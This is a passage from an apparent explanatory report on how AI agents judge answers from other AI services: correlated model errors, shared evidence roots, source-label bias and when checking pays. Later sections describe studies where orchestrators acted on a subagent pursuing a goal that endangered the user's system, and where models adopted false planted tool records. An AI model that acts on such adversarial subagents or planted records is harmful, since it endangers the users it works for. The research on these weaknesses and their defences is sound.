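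*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) provides separate evidence for going back to the source material, using 56 small text games with hidden rules. Eight agents each played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next player. They learned less than one agent that played all eight games and remembered everything. In another version, the agent writing each note could read the full record of earlier games, but the next player still received only the note. On the ten games where handovers had reduced learning the most, access to the full record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

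Choosing the worst games probably inflates these percentages. Across all 56 games, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered about 61%. Instructions to write better notes, such as listing what was confirmed and what was still open, made little difference. Most of the loss came from summarizing summaries, which an agent also does when it condenses an answer service's reply for its orchestrator.

Passing on raw material also has drawbacks. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over interrupted tasks and found that full logs were large and noisy, although agents that received them often needed fewer steps later. In the formal model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a summary helps the next agent by giving it less to read and harms it by leaving things out, so comparing results shows only the net effect. Short passages from cited pages are a reasonable compromise for facts such as a revenue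 figure, if they include the year.

Two of the services compared earlier, OpenAI and Google Cloud, don't return such passages, so an agent that uses either must fetch the cited pages itself to give its orchestrator anything other than prose.

An orchestrator can also leave out details when it delegates to a subagent. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator delegated parts of software projects, and in 29 of 292 builds (9.9%) it failed to pass on a detail it already had. The same can happen when an orchestrator queries an answer service. If it knows that it needs the 2025 figure but asks only for the firm's revenue, the service can return $4.2 billion, the figure for a different year, with a faithful citation. A test of the service against its own inputs would find no error.

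## Do several AI services that agree provide independent confirmation?

An agent that doubts the $4.2 billion revenue figure can ask a second answer service the same question. If the second service also returns $4.2 billion, the figure is more likely to be right. This agreement is weaker evidence the more often the two services make the same mistake, either because their models learned it in training or because both read the same page or copies of it.

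### The arithmetic of agreement

If two services each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, such as whether a firm's revenue rose in 2025, and their errors are independent, both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions and both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. They give the same answer in both cases, so they agree on 68% of questions and are right on 64/68, or about 94%, of those.

Now suppose both are wrong together on 12% of questions. Each service is still wrong on 20%, so each is wrong alone on 8%, and both are right on the remaining 72%. When they agree, they are right 72/84 = 86% of the time, which is not much better than the 80% for one service alone.

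| Errors | Both right | Both wrong | Services disagree | Right when they agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 64% | 4% | 32% | 94% |
| Partly shared | 72% | 12% | 16% | 86% |
| Identical | 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |

Services that share errors also agree more often, so a caller can't treat frequent agreement as a sign that two services are reliable.

For estimates and forecasts, which an agent can average, a standard formula gives the number of independent sources that *n* correlated ones are worth:

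effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between the errors of two sources. *Hidden Clones* (2026) credits the formula to Kish, who published it in 1965. Averaging *n* estimates divides the variance of the error by the effective number, which equals *n* if *r* is 0. As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 a hundred sources count as fewer than two independent ones. The formula also applies to repeated attempts by one model. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6.

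### Three forecasters that count as 1.2

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters (3/(1 + 2 × 0.77)). Spiro calls them "a single oracle with noise" and cites earlier research that found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

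The 0.77 error correlation is weaker evidence of shared thinking than it looks. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so all forecasters' errors tend to be negative when an event happens and positive when it doesn't. Two unconnected programs that each picked a probability at random would have an error correlation of 0.75 on events that happen half the time. The 1.2 means that averaging the three models would improve their forecasts very little, but not that they share beliefs. A better sign of shared bias is that all three overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

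*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) largely avoids this problem. It tested 15 small models on Fermi estimation, or rough guesses at quantities that are hard to look up. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures that extreme answers distort less. The correlation stayed between 0.60 and 0.69 after the researchers adjusted for the general tendency of errors to vary with the size of the true answer. At a correlation of 0.65, the 15 models provide as much information as about 1.5 independent models. Models from the same family did not have noticeably more similar errors than models from different families.

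### Why accurate models share wrong answers

A more direct measure is how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong option. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, calculated this from published answers on two leaderboards. On Helm, with 71 models, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

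This measure matters because two services that are wrong in different ways will disagree, so the agent can tell there is an error. If the services with partly shared errors in the first table gave the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both were wrong, the answers they agreed on would be right 72/(72 + 7.2) = 91% of the time.

More accurate models shared more of their wrong answers. On Helm, the researchers' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would share 60% of their wrong answers, rising to 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Being from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company and architecture together added 14 points, while higher accuracy added only about 5.

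The regression doesn't explain why accuracy has this effect. One likely reason is that a weak model gets many questions wrong by guessing, so its errors are scattered across the wrong options, while a strong model mostly fails on questions where one wrong option is tempting. Strong models also learn from much of the same web text. And some of their shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key, which would mark two models wrong for giving the same right answer.

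AI models with different brand names can make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models. If an agent consulted services built on them, their agreement would provide little independent confirmation.

### When a vote beats the best model

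*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without web access, on 305 multiple-choice questions about Colombian law. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure may not be comparable with the 60% on Helm, because it may be the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. By that measure, two failing models that guessed at random would average 67%.

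A majority vote of all 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but a vote doesn't identify which one. Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting doesn't help is too strong, because the 15 models averaged about 75% and only four beat the vote. An agent should ask the best service if it knows which one that is. Otherwise, it would do better with the vote than with a service picked blindly.

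The vote also did badly because it counted the weakest models' answers as much as the strongest models'. Other studies combined models that were closer in accuracy. *BioEVAL* (2026) pooled the top models on bioengineering questions, and *SLMJury* (2026) pooled small models that judged whether answers were correct. *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles, Feature-Based Reranking and Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Legal Information Processing* (2026) combined models from several families on legal questions.

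| Study | Voters | Best single model | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manrique and colleagues | All 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| *SLMJury* | Best panel of three | 89.55% | 89.61% |
| *BioEVAL* | Top five models | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| *Cross-Architecture LLM Ensembles* | Nine, from several families | 84.9% | 91.9% |

Only the last vote brought a large gain. In that study, pairs of models from different families disagreed on 17.5% of questions, compared with 11.4% for pairs from the same family. The best vote among copies of one model with different prompts reached 87.2%, so roughly two thirds of the gain came from mixing families.

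Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, work out the theory for yes-or-no questions. If errors are independent, the best panel consists simply of the most accurate models. If errors are correlated, a less accurate model that fails on different questions can be worth more than another strong one. No panel, however large, can then push its error rate below a floor:

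floor = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √ρ)

*e* is each model's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores that determine whether each model errs. If each service is wrong 20% of the time and any two are both wrong 12% of the time, ρ is about 0.75. The floor is then about 17%, so even an unlimited number of such services would together answer only about 83% of questions correctly.

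Agreement is stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared two ways of choosing among 12 candidate answers from one model, Qwen3-235B. The first picked Qwen's most common answer. The second picked the answer favoured by a panel of models from different companies, each of which had solved the problem without seeing the others' work.

| Test | Qwen's most common answer | Panel's answer | Whole panel agreed on one wrong answer |
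| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 56.7% | 0% |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 65.4% | 72.6% | 4.0% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 33.3% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 43.8% | 46.2% | 14.3% |

An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so models that make different mistakes rarely reach the same answer. The 20-point gain is six problems out of 30. Some of it may be due to the other models being better at mathematics than Qwen, although Liu reports that mixed panels also did better when the models' accuracy was matched. The GPQA scores look too low, and a fault in Liu's set-up may have lowered them. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, was right on about half of the same set.

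Asking one model repeatedly is a poor substitute for asking several models. Ding collected 50 answers per question from GPT-4.1. In 77% of the GPQA results, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

An agent looking up a company's revenue is likely to come across only a few wrong figures: last year's revenue, one division's revenue, or a forecast. Two services could therefore easily both return the 2024 figure, even though revenue, like an AIME answer, could be almost any number.

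### Choosing models that fail on different questions

The way models write might reveal which of them share errors, even if company names don't. For *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected about 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They ran pairs of responses through a compression program, which shortens text by exploiting repeated patterns. If two responses take up much less space compressed together than separately, they share patterns. They then removed the part of this measure that depends only on how often each character appears.

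Models whose prose shared fewer patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated tests. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete overlap, the overlap in wrong answers averaged 0.167 for pairs with the most similar patterns and 0.086 for pairs with the least similar. Similarity in meaning did not predict this overlap, which averaged 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the least similar.

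The method needs no answer key, so a developer could use it on services whose workings are secret. But it only weakly predicts shared failure for any particular pair. With accuracy and similarity in meaning held constant, the rank correlation with shared failure was −0.22, or about 5% of the variation. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing dissimilar models improves a vote. The models they tested had no tools, whereas a service that searches the web can also make the same mistake as another service because both read the same bad page.

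### Many pages, one evidence root

Two very different models will return the same false figure if both accurately report what they read on pages that copied it from one newspaper. The newspaper is the pages' evidence root, the original source they all trace back to. False corroboration means counting such pages as independent support.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed the service's own check for correctness. In 85 of them (33.2%), the answer cited several web addresses for its main claim, but all the support came from one evidence root. Excluding the 27 answers that had no valid citation or only one supporting source, the share was 85 of 229, or 37%.

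The audit covers one service and mainly Chinese material, and Zhao and colleagues warn against extrapolating from it. Because it left out wrong answers, it also can't show whether false corroboration makes an answer more likely to be wrong. The audit does show that the number of links is a poor guide to the number of independent sources. Nearly every answer passed when the researchers counted distinct websites.

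Copying is also common in the material that search engines index. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection and so left out the matches for many copied articles. In a labelled sample of 150 matched pairs, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated and 8 reproduced a press release. Most of the rest were false matches caused by shared boilerplate.

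A single root isn't always a weakness. Every correct report of a company's revenue ultimately comes from the company's accounts, so an answer that cites only those accounts has one root and good support. The two Microsoft documents in Parallel's example also share a root, so checking the first against the second can catch a copying error in the first but not a miscount by Microsoft.

### How to trace a root

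Zhao and colleagues wrote rules for counting independent sources, or roots, as part of a method for training search agents. The agent takes only the pages that support the claim and checks where each one got its support. It follows phrases such as "according to" back to the source they name, then looks for pages that share long identical passages, quotations or unusually specific numbers. Pages with the same origin count as one root. A page that only summarises other outlets' reports adds no root, while two reporters who separately interviewed witnesses to the same event count as two.

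Suppose three pages give the invented firm's 2025 revenue as $4.2 billion. A newspaper credits a news agency, a finance site reprints the news agency's story, and a blog links to the newspaper. All three trace back to the news agency, so the AI agent has only one source and should look for what the news agency relied on. If the figure came from the firm's accounts, the AI agent can open those and find $3.9 billion. A shared mistake is stronger evidence of a common source than a shared correct figure, because several writers could each copy the correct figure from the accounts but are unlikely to each pick the wrong year independently.

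Software can do part of this work. Metales and colleagues tested two detectors. One compares wording, and the other checks whether a later article contains names, numbers or dates that an earlier one lacks. They ran the detectors on lightly edited reprints, articles that language models had rewritten, and pairs of articles that people had judged to share a source.

| Material | Wording detector | New-details detector |
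| --- | --- | --- |
| Lightly edited reprints | 92% caught | Not reported |
| Rewrites by three language models | 0% caught | 81–91% caught |
| Rewrites with invented details | Not reported | 74% caught |
| News reports that share a source | Not reported | 17% caught |
| Independent reports of the same event | Not reported | 1% wrongly flagged |

The 17% is the most relevant figure for ordinary news because a journalist who rewrites a press release usually adds some names and numbers, which makes the article look independent. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (2026) found a similar weakness in rules for what agents may add to a shared memory. Rules that checked for independent sources rejected every verbatim copy but accepted 65% to 72% of reworded ones. Only a rule with access to the true origin of each claim rejected every copy.

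Accepting any claim that appears to have two independent sources is risky when some copies go undetected. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, each false claim arrived as one original and ten copies, and the detector recognised each copy 92% of the time. It missed at least one copy for 1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 57% of the false claims, and the rule accepted those claims because a missed copy looked like a second source. A liar could raise that share by sending more copies. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because those had only one source.

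Removing the copies and letting a language model judge the remaining articles worked better, since repetition can make a model more willing to believe a claim. The researchers inserted invented claims into 15,084 real articles and gave the judge only one article from each group of suspected copies. Without this filtering, the small model phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of the false claims. With it, phi4 accepted 9% when the articles were copies, 14% when they were rewrites and 34% when they were rewrites with invented details. The share of true claims that phi4 accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved about as much on false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell by 10 points. Neither detector helps against people who agree on a lie and write it up separately.

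### What a second model, a second index and the primary source add

*Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes a check that, before counting two reports as corroboration, compares who passed on each one, which model family processed it and where the information came from. This is sensible because each kind of difference protects against a different mistake. The search index, the stored collection of pages that a search engine looks through, also matters because two services with different models may share one and receive the same pages.

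The table shows what each addition could do for the revenue answer.

| Cause of the wrong figure | Different model | Different index | The firm's 2025 accounts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model misread the year | Often helps | Helps if a new page shows the year more clearly | Settle the question |
| A news story had the wrong figure and other sites copied it | Rarely helps | Helps if it finds a page with another root | Settle the question |
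| The accounts are false | Doesn't help | Helps if it finds an independent investigation | Don't help |

Nobody seems to have measured how much a second index adds. It may return only more copies of the same story, so the agent still has to trace them to their original sources. When an agent asks a second service, it should leave the first answer out of the question, because Gong and colleagues found that a wrong answer can displace a correct one.

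An agent can check a revenue figure better by reading the company's accounts than by asking any number of additional AI services. For a disputed fact, such as why a factory closed, the agent needs a source independent of the company's own statement, like an inspector's report or interviews with the workers.

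## What makes an agent believe one source over another?

If one service gives the invented firm's 2025 revenue as $4.2 billion and another gives $3.9 billion, an agent that can't check the accounts has to choose between two plausible figures. It may go by who published each figure, how often it appears, or whether the source is labelled an expert, an AI or untrusted. Researchers have tested the effect of these clues by changing only the clue and keeping the claim the same.

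### Institutions over individuals

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested 13 open models on 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. Each pair was two tables that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not rely on knowledge from training to choose.

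The researchers recorded the probability that a model gave to version A, first without sources and then with a source named for each table:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives version A a 50% probability when neither table names a source, and 65% when table A names a government agency and table B a social media user. Its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the original 50% removes any preference the model already had for version A. The researchers also showed the tables in both orders, because models tend to favour one position.

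All the sources were invented too. Every model preferred a claim with a source to one marked "No source available". Across models, government agencies ranked first and newspapers second, ahead of named people and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Overall, the models also favored newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. These preferences are a reasonable default for a date of birth, but less so for a disputed fact, such as why a factory closed.

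A developer can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers mostly matched the models' choices, but in 38 of 195 comparisons the answers significantly favoured the opposite source.

Source names also affect models' choices in real searches. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The researchers compared results from different sites that met the same requirements, showing each result in every position. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar retailer.

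They then compared pairs of results in which one met one fewer requirement than the other. When the agent selected exactly one of the two, it chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and domains) if that result came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site. With the sites reversed, the figure was 2%. Site names may not explain the whole gap. A site counted as preferred because agents chose its results more often in the same runs, so its results may have been better in ways the requirements didn't capture. But names do have some effect, because relabelling the same result with a preferred site's name raised its selection rate in every model and domain.

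Song and colleagues found that agents relied more on the source when information was missing, and that supplying the information reduced their source preference. If the same is true of facts, an agent that receives a revenue figure without its year or a supporting passage will rely more on the publisher's name. A prompt warning against preconceptions also reduced the preference, though *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that simple prompts are often too weak to override source preferences.

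### Repetition can reverse the ranking

In the tests with invented facts, Schuster and colleagues also tested a government agency's claims against those of social media users who outnumbered it or repeated themselves. The table shows the average change in source preference.

| What supported the social media version | Change in preference | Version the models favoured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two users, each with a copy of the table | 33.9 points | Social media |
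| Two users named above one table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

The models responded about five times as strongly to a second copy from the same user, which adds no evidence, as to agreement from a second user. An agent whose search returns many reprints of one news story is therefore at risk of giving the story too much weight, even if every reprint names the same news agency. Telling the models to judge credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect but usually did not restore the original ranking.

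Schuster and colleagues repeated the test of source types with a third possible answer, "Can't be answered", which was arguably correct when neither table named a source. Only one of the 13 models gave this answer more than half of the probability on average.

To fix the repetition problem, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model. The copy received each conflict with one of the tables repeated, and learned to give the same probabilities as the untrained original gave without the repetition. A second part of the training kept the copy's answers to unrepeated conflicts close to the original's. The final version also had a prompt telling it to consider credibility. The sources in training were only newspapers and named people, while those in the test were government agencies and social media users.

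| Government agency against | Preference for the agency, before and after | Effect of repeating the other side, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No named source | 29.6 → 21.5 points | 45.9 → 9.6 points |
| Social media user | 3.4 → 9.1 points | 33.2 → 7.2 points |

The effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in the first case and 78.3% in the second. Before the repair, repetition had far more influence than the source in both cases. Afterwards, the model should favor the agency over a repeated social media post, but only by about two points. Schuster and colleagues repaired only this model, and they don't know whether the method works on realistic documents. In their tests, software could simply have deleted the duplicate table, but reworded copies are harder to remove.

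### When the source is another AI

None of the four source types is an AI service. The closest test is in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026), which asked four models yes-or-no questions and added a hint such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO". In other versions, the nine were friends or other LLMs. The hint was right about half the time. The table shows how often the models answered wrongly with no hint and with a wrong hint.

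| Test | No hint, range across models | Nine experts were wrong | Nine LLMs were wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions about a short passage | 10–12% | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Questions needing several steps of reasoning | 4–11% | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgments | 13–38% | 63.9% | 38.7% |

On the passage questions, the models' error rate rose by about 25 points when nine experts agreed on a wrong answer, but by only about five points when nine LLMs did. The models gave other LLMs roughly the same weight as friends. In a second experiment, the models saw an LLM disagree with a human, who was either an expert or a friend. When the models changed their answers to passage questions, they moved towards the human's answer 91% of the time if the human was an expert, but only 40% of the time if the human was a friend.

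This seems to conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that agents often passed on a subagent's false claim. The results probably differ because those agents hadn't read the documents in question, whereas Bajaj and Tiganj's models could mostly answer the questions themselves. Discounting AI sources does little to help an agent that has no other information.

How much models trust AI sources may also be changing. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) describes a mid-2024 study in which eight models rated their trust in each kind of source from 1 to 100. Human experts scored between 5 and 31 points higher than "an algorithm", depending on the model, and "an LLM agent" scored lower than an algorithm. Yet when the models saw ten past predictions from an expert and ten from an algorithm, most bet on the algorithm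 too often, even when it had been right half the time and the expert 90% of the time. Bo and colleagues repeated the study in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The average gap in trust had almost vanished, and the models were much better at betting on the stronger predictor.

### Do models resist labels better than people?

Other researchers have labelled whole texts as written by a person or by an AI. *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) found that models were more likely to cite documents labelled as human-written, even when an AI had written them. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Label Effects* that people and AI judges both trusted the same information more when it was labelled as human-written.

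However, *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found that authorship labels swayed models less than people. The researchers showed 505 people news comments, half of which contained a logical fallacy, such as the argument that a practice must be right because it is traditional. Each person saw one kind of authorship label throughout, or none. People rated the logic of the fallacious comments at 3.35 out of 5 when the label said "written by human" and 2.53 when it said AI. Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels after correction for multiple comparisons.

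*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) found that AI models favored text labeled as human-written, and did so more strongly than people. People and 13 AI models chose which of two passages, one by the French writer Raymond Queneau and the other by GPT-4, better matched a literary style. The models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with true labels, and 64.1% with the labels swapped. The difference between true and swapped labels was 34.3 percentage points for the models and 13.7 for people.

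Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A fallacy is visible in the comment itself, and the models rated each comment separately. Judging style is more subjective, and the models had no overall preference between the two passages, so a label could easily decide the choice. If so, models should resist labels best when they can check a claim against something they have read. An agent comparing two revenue figures without seeing the accounts is more like the models that judged style.

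An agent's explanation may not reveal that a source label influenced its judgement. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that AI judges most favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, then a human, then an LLM, then an unknown source. The judges almost never mentioned the labels in their explanations.

### Labels inside a team of agents

An orchestrator often sees a label showing each subagent's model or whether the subagent belongs to the orchestrator's own model family. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how such labels affect the orchestrator's choices in 1,890 constructed tasks. In each task, one of four subagents had a goal that put the user's system at risk, and the other three were on the user's side. The study covered 16 systems, each combining one of eight orchestrator models with one of three harnesses, the software that connects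 a model to its tools and subagents.

When one subagent gave a risky response and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still acted on the risky one in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% for Minimax-M3 in one harness to 100.0% for Kimi-K2.6 in another. Asking more subagents helped only partly. In tasks where the orchestrator consulted all four subagents and one recommended a dangerous action, a safer response was available 84.0% of the time, but the orchestrator acted on it only 25.0% of the time.

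The 72.0% applies to a small part of the data. The paper lists 760 runs in which the risky subagent stayed in control after a contradiction, less than 3% of the 27,826 valid runs, so the rates for individual systems may be based on few cases. These rates also don't track actual damage. The two Kimi models had the highest rates in their harness, 92.0% and 100.0%, but the lowest harm scores. Mao and colleagues take this as a warning that low harm can hide bad decisions, but these orchestrators may also have often used a harmless part of the risky response.

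The next table shows what happened when the labels for the orchestrator's own family and for outside models were reversed.

| Share of tasks in which | True labels | Reversed labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky subagent received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response governed what the team did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

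The labels had a much larger effect on whether the orchestrator obtained the risky response than on whether it acted on that response. Some of the differences may not be due to the labels, because the set of models behind the subagents changed along with the labels in the paper's printed examples. The paper doesn't report whether these sets were balanced in the overall comparison.

Mao and colleagues also tried three defences with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. Hiding the labels was the most consistent, improving 20 of 24 scores (eight measures in each of three harnesses). But the harm score got worse in two harnesses, rising from 17.6 to 18.1 and from 20.6 to 22.1, and improved in the third, falling from 16.7 to 14.4. Proving to the orchestrator that the labels were genuine raised the harm score in all three, to as much as 24.1. With a verified name, the orchestrator knows which model it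 is dealing with, but not whether that model's advice is safe. The third defence, a compulsory check before acting, helped in two harnesses but mostly made things worse in the third, which returned the fewest responses to the orchestrator.

An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs. On 96 of them, its chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.72, both for harm and for the measure behind the 72.0%. That is high enough to trust the large differences but not a change of half a point in harm. Every task contained a subagent with a bad goal, so these rates don't show how often ordinary teams go wrong.

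### Following peers and ignoring their records

An agent that has worked with the same partners before could rely on their past results instead of their labels. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two small models, of about 3 billion parameters each, do this. Each model saw five earlier rounds in which one peer was always right and the other always wrong, followed by a new problem with both peers' answers. The researchers trained the models this way, rewarding only correct final answers. They then tested the models on problems where the previously reliable peer was wrong and the other was right, and on problems where both were wrong.

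The table gives results for the Qwen model. Trained without peers, it solved 64.9% of the mathematics problems and 63.5% of the programming problems.

| Problems | What peers shared | One peer right, as before | Roles swapped | Both peers wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Answers only | 73.0% | 62.2% | 5.4% |
| Mathematics | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Programming | Answers only | 75.7% | 67.6% | 12.2% |
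| Programming | Answers and reasoning | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |

Accuracy changed little when the roles were swapped, although a model that relied on track records would have done very badly. Zhou and colleagues therefore conclude that the models mostly ignored the records. Ignoring them did little harm, because the models could read the reasoning and usually recognise the better solution. Records matter more when an agent receives an answer without reasoning, as it often does from an answer service.

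When both peers were wrong, the Qwen model did far worse than the version that had never seen peers, so it was evidently following them on problems it could have solved. It may have learned to do so in training, where one of the two peers was always right and choosing between them was a better strategy than solving the problem independently. The scores are consistent with test sets of only 37 mathematics and 74 programming problems, so the fall from 86.5% to 81.1% would be a difference of two problems. The drop when both peers were wrong is much too large to be chance, and it is consistent with the reversals that Gong and colleagues found.

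### Does it help to mark a source as untrusted?

A developer can also state which sources an agent may rely on. In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in 450 tasks where an agent had to choose its next action, such as which tool to call and with what values. They added a claim and varied only whether it was marked as trusted or untrusted. When the claim contradicted the correct action, changing the mark altered the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases. When the claim supported the correct action, changing the mark altered the choice in 1.7% of cases.

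Most of the added claims had no effect under either mark, so these low figures don't show that the agents ignored the marks. The error rates show the marks' effect more clearly. Across five open models, the agents chose wrongly 6.7% of the time without the added claim, 9.5% with a contradicting claim marked untrusted, and 12.2% with the same claim marked trusted. The untrusted claim therefore raised the error rate about half as much as the trusted one, although the instructions said it should not determine the action at all. Without those instructions, the error rate with an untrusted claim was 14.9%. Most of the improvement from the instructions came from two of the five models, and one model did slightly worse with them.

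Untrusted information can also be harmless until better information is removed. In one task from Liao and colleagues, a traveller had authorised two bags, but an outdated preference was for four. Qwen3-4B correctly chose two. When the researchers removed the authorisation, it chose four, and when they also removed the outdated preference, it went back to two. They found this pattern in 2.4% of comparisons. The tasks deliberately mixed good and bad evidence, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

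Marking a claim as unchecked had even less effect in a small experiment reported in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026). Claude Opus 5 had to give an item's colour code or abstain, and its only evidence was a planted record.

| How the code reached the model | Adopted a false code | Gave the code when it was true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier message from the model itself | 0 of 22 | 0 of 12 |
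| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 11 of 12 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked", with other added details | 15 of 24 | 3 of 12 |

The marked version did not protect the model from false codes, and it made the model use true ones less often. The marked record also differed in other ways, so the word "unchecked" may not be the cause. The results were also unstable. When Bronder repeated the test of the plain tool result four days later, it misled the model in only 7 of 24 trials.

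Something other than the tool format apparently persuaded the model. In a later test, the user announced two records in advance and asked the model to inspect both. The model adopted the false code in all 60 trials when it arrived as ordinary text, and in 57 of 60 when it arrived as a tool result. This was fairly reasonable, since the user had pointed to the record and nothing contradicted it. In a separate run, the model had a checking tool that could look up the true code. It used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a false code.

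## When is it worth checking an answer, and do agents check at the right times?

An agent that has received the $4.2 billion revenue figure can use it at once or check it first. Most checks only confirm an answer that was already right, so whether to pay for one depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the probability that the answer is wrong
- *d*, the probability that a check catches the error if there is one
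- *L*, the loss from acting on a wrong answer
- *C*, the cost of the check

A check prevents the loss only if the answer is wrong and the check catches the error. It therefore saves *p* × *d* × *L* on average, and the agent should check when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Suppose a check costs $5 and catches 80% of errors, and acting on a wrong answer loses $100. If 10% of a service's answers are wrong, a check saves 0.10 × 0.8 × $100 = $8 on average, which is more than it costs. If 3% are wrong, it saves only $2.40, and the agent should use the answer unchecked. The break-even error rate is $5 / (0.8 × $100), or 6.25%.

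The kind of check affects both *d* and *C*. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that verify references, found that rule-based programs cost a fraction of a cent per reference, while a single language model call costs cents. Letting the model use tools multiplied the cost by two to five without a proportional gain. Checking with a second answer service works less well the more errors it shares with the first. In the earlier example of two services that are each wrong 20% of the time, the second would catch 80% of the first one's errors if their errors were independent, but only 40% if both were wrong on 12% of questions.

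### False alarms and a third option

A check can also reject a correct answer. If it does so with probability *f*, and losing a correct answer costs *F*, the agent should check when

*p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *F* > *C*

When *f* is 10% and *F* is 40, the average loss from false alarms is 0.9 × 0.1 × 40 = 3.6. This reduces the saving from the check from 8 to 4.4, so the check is no longer worth 5.

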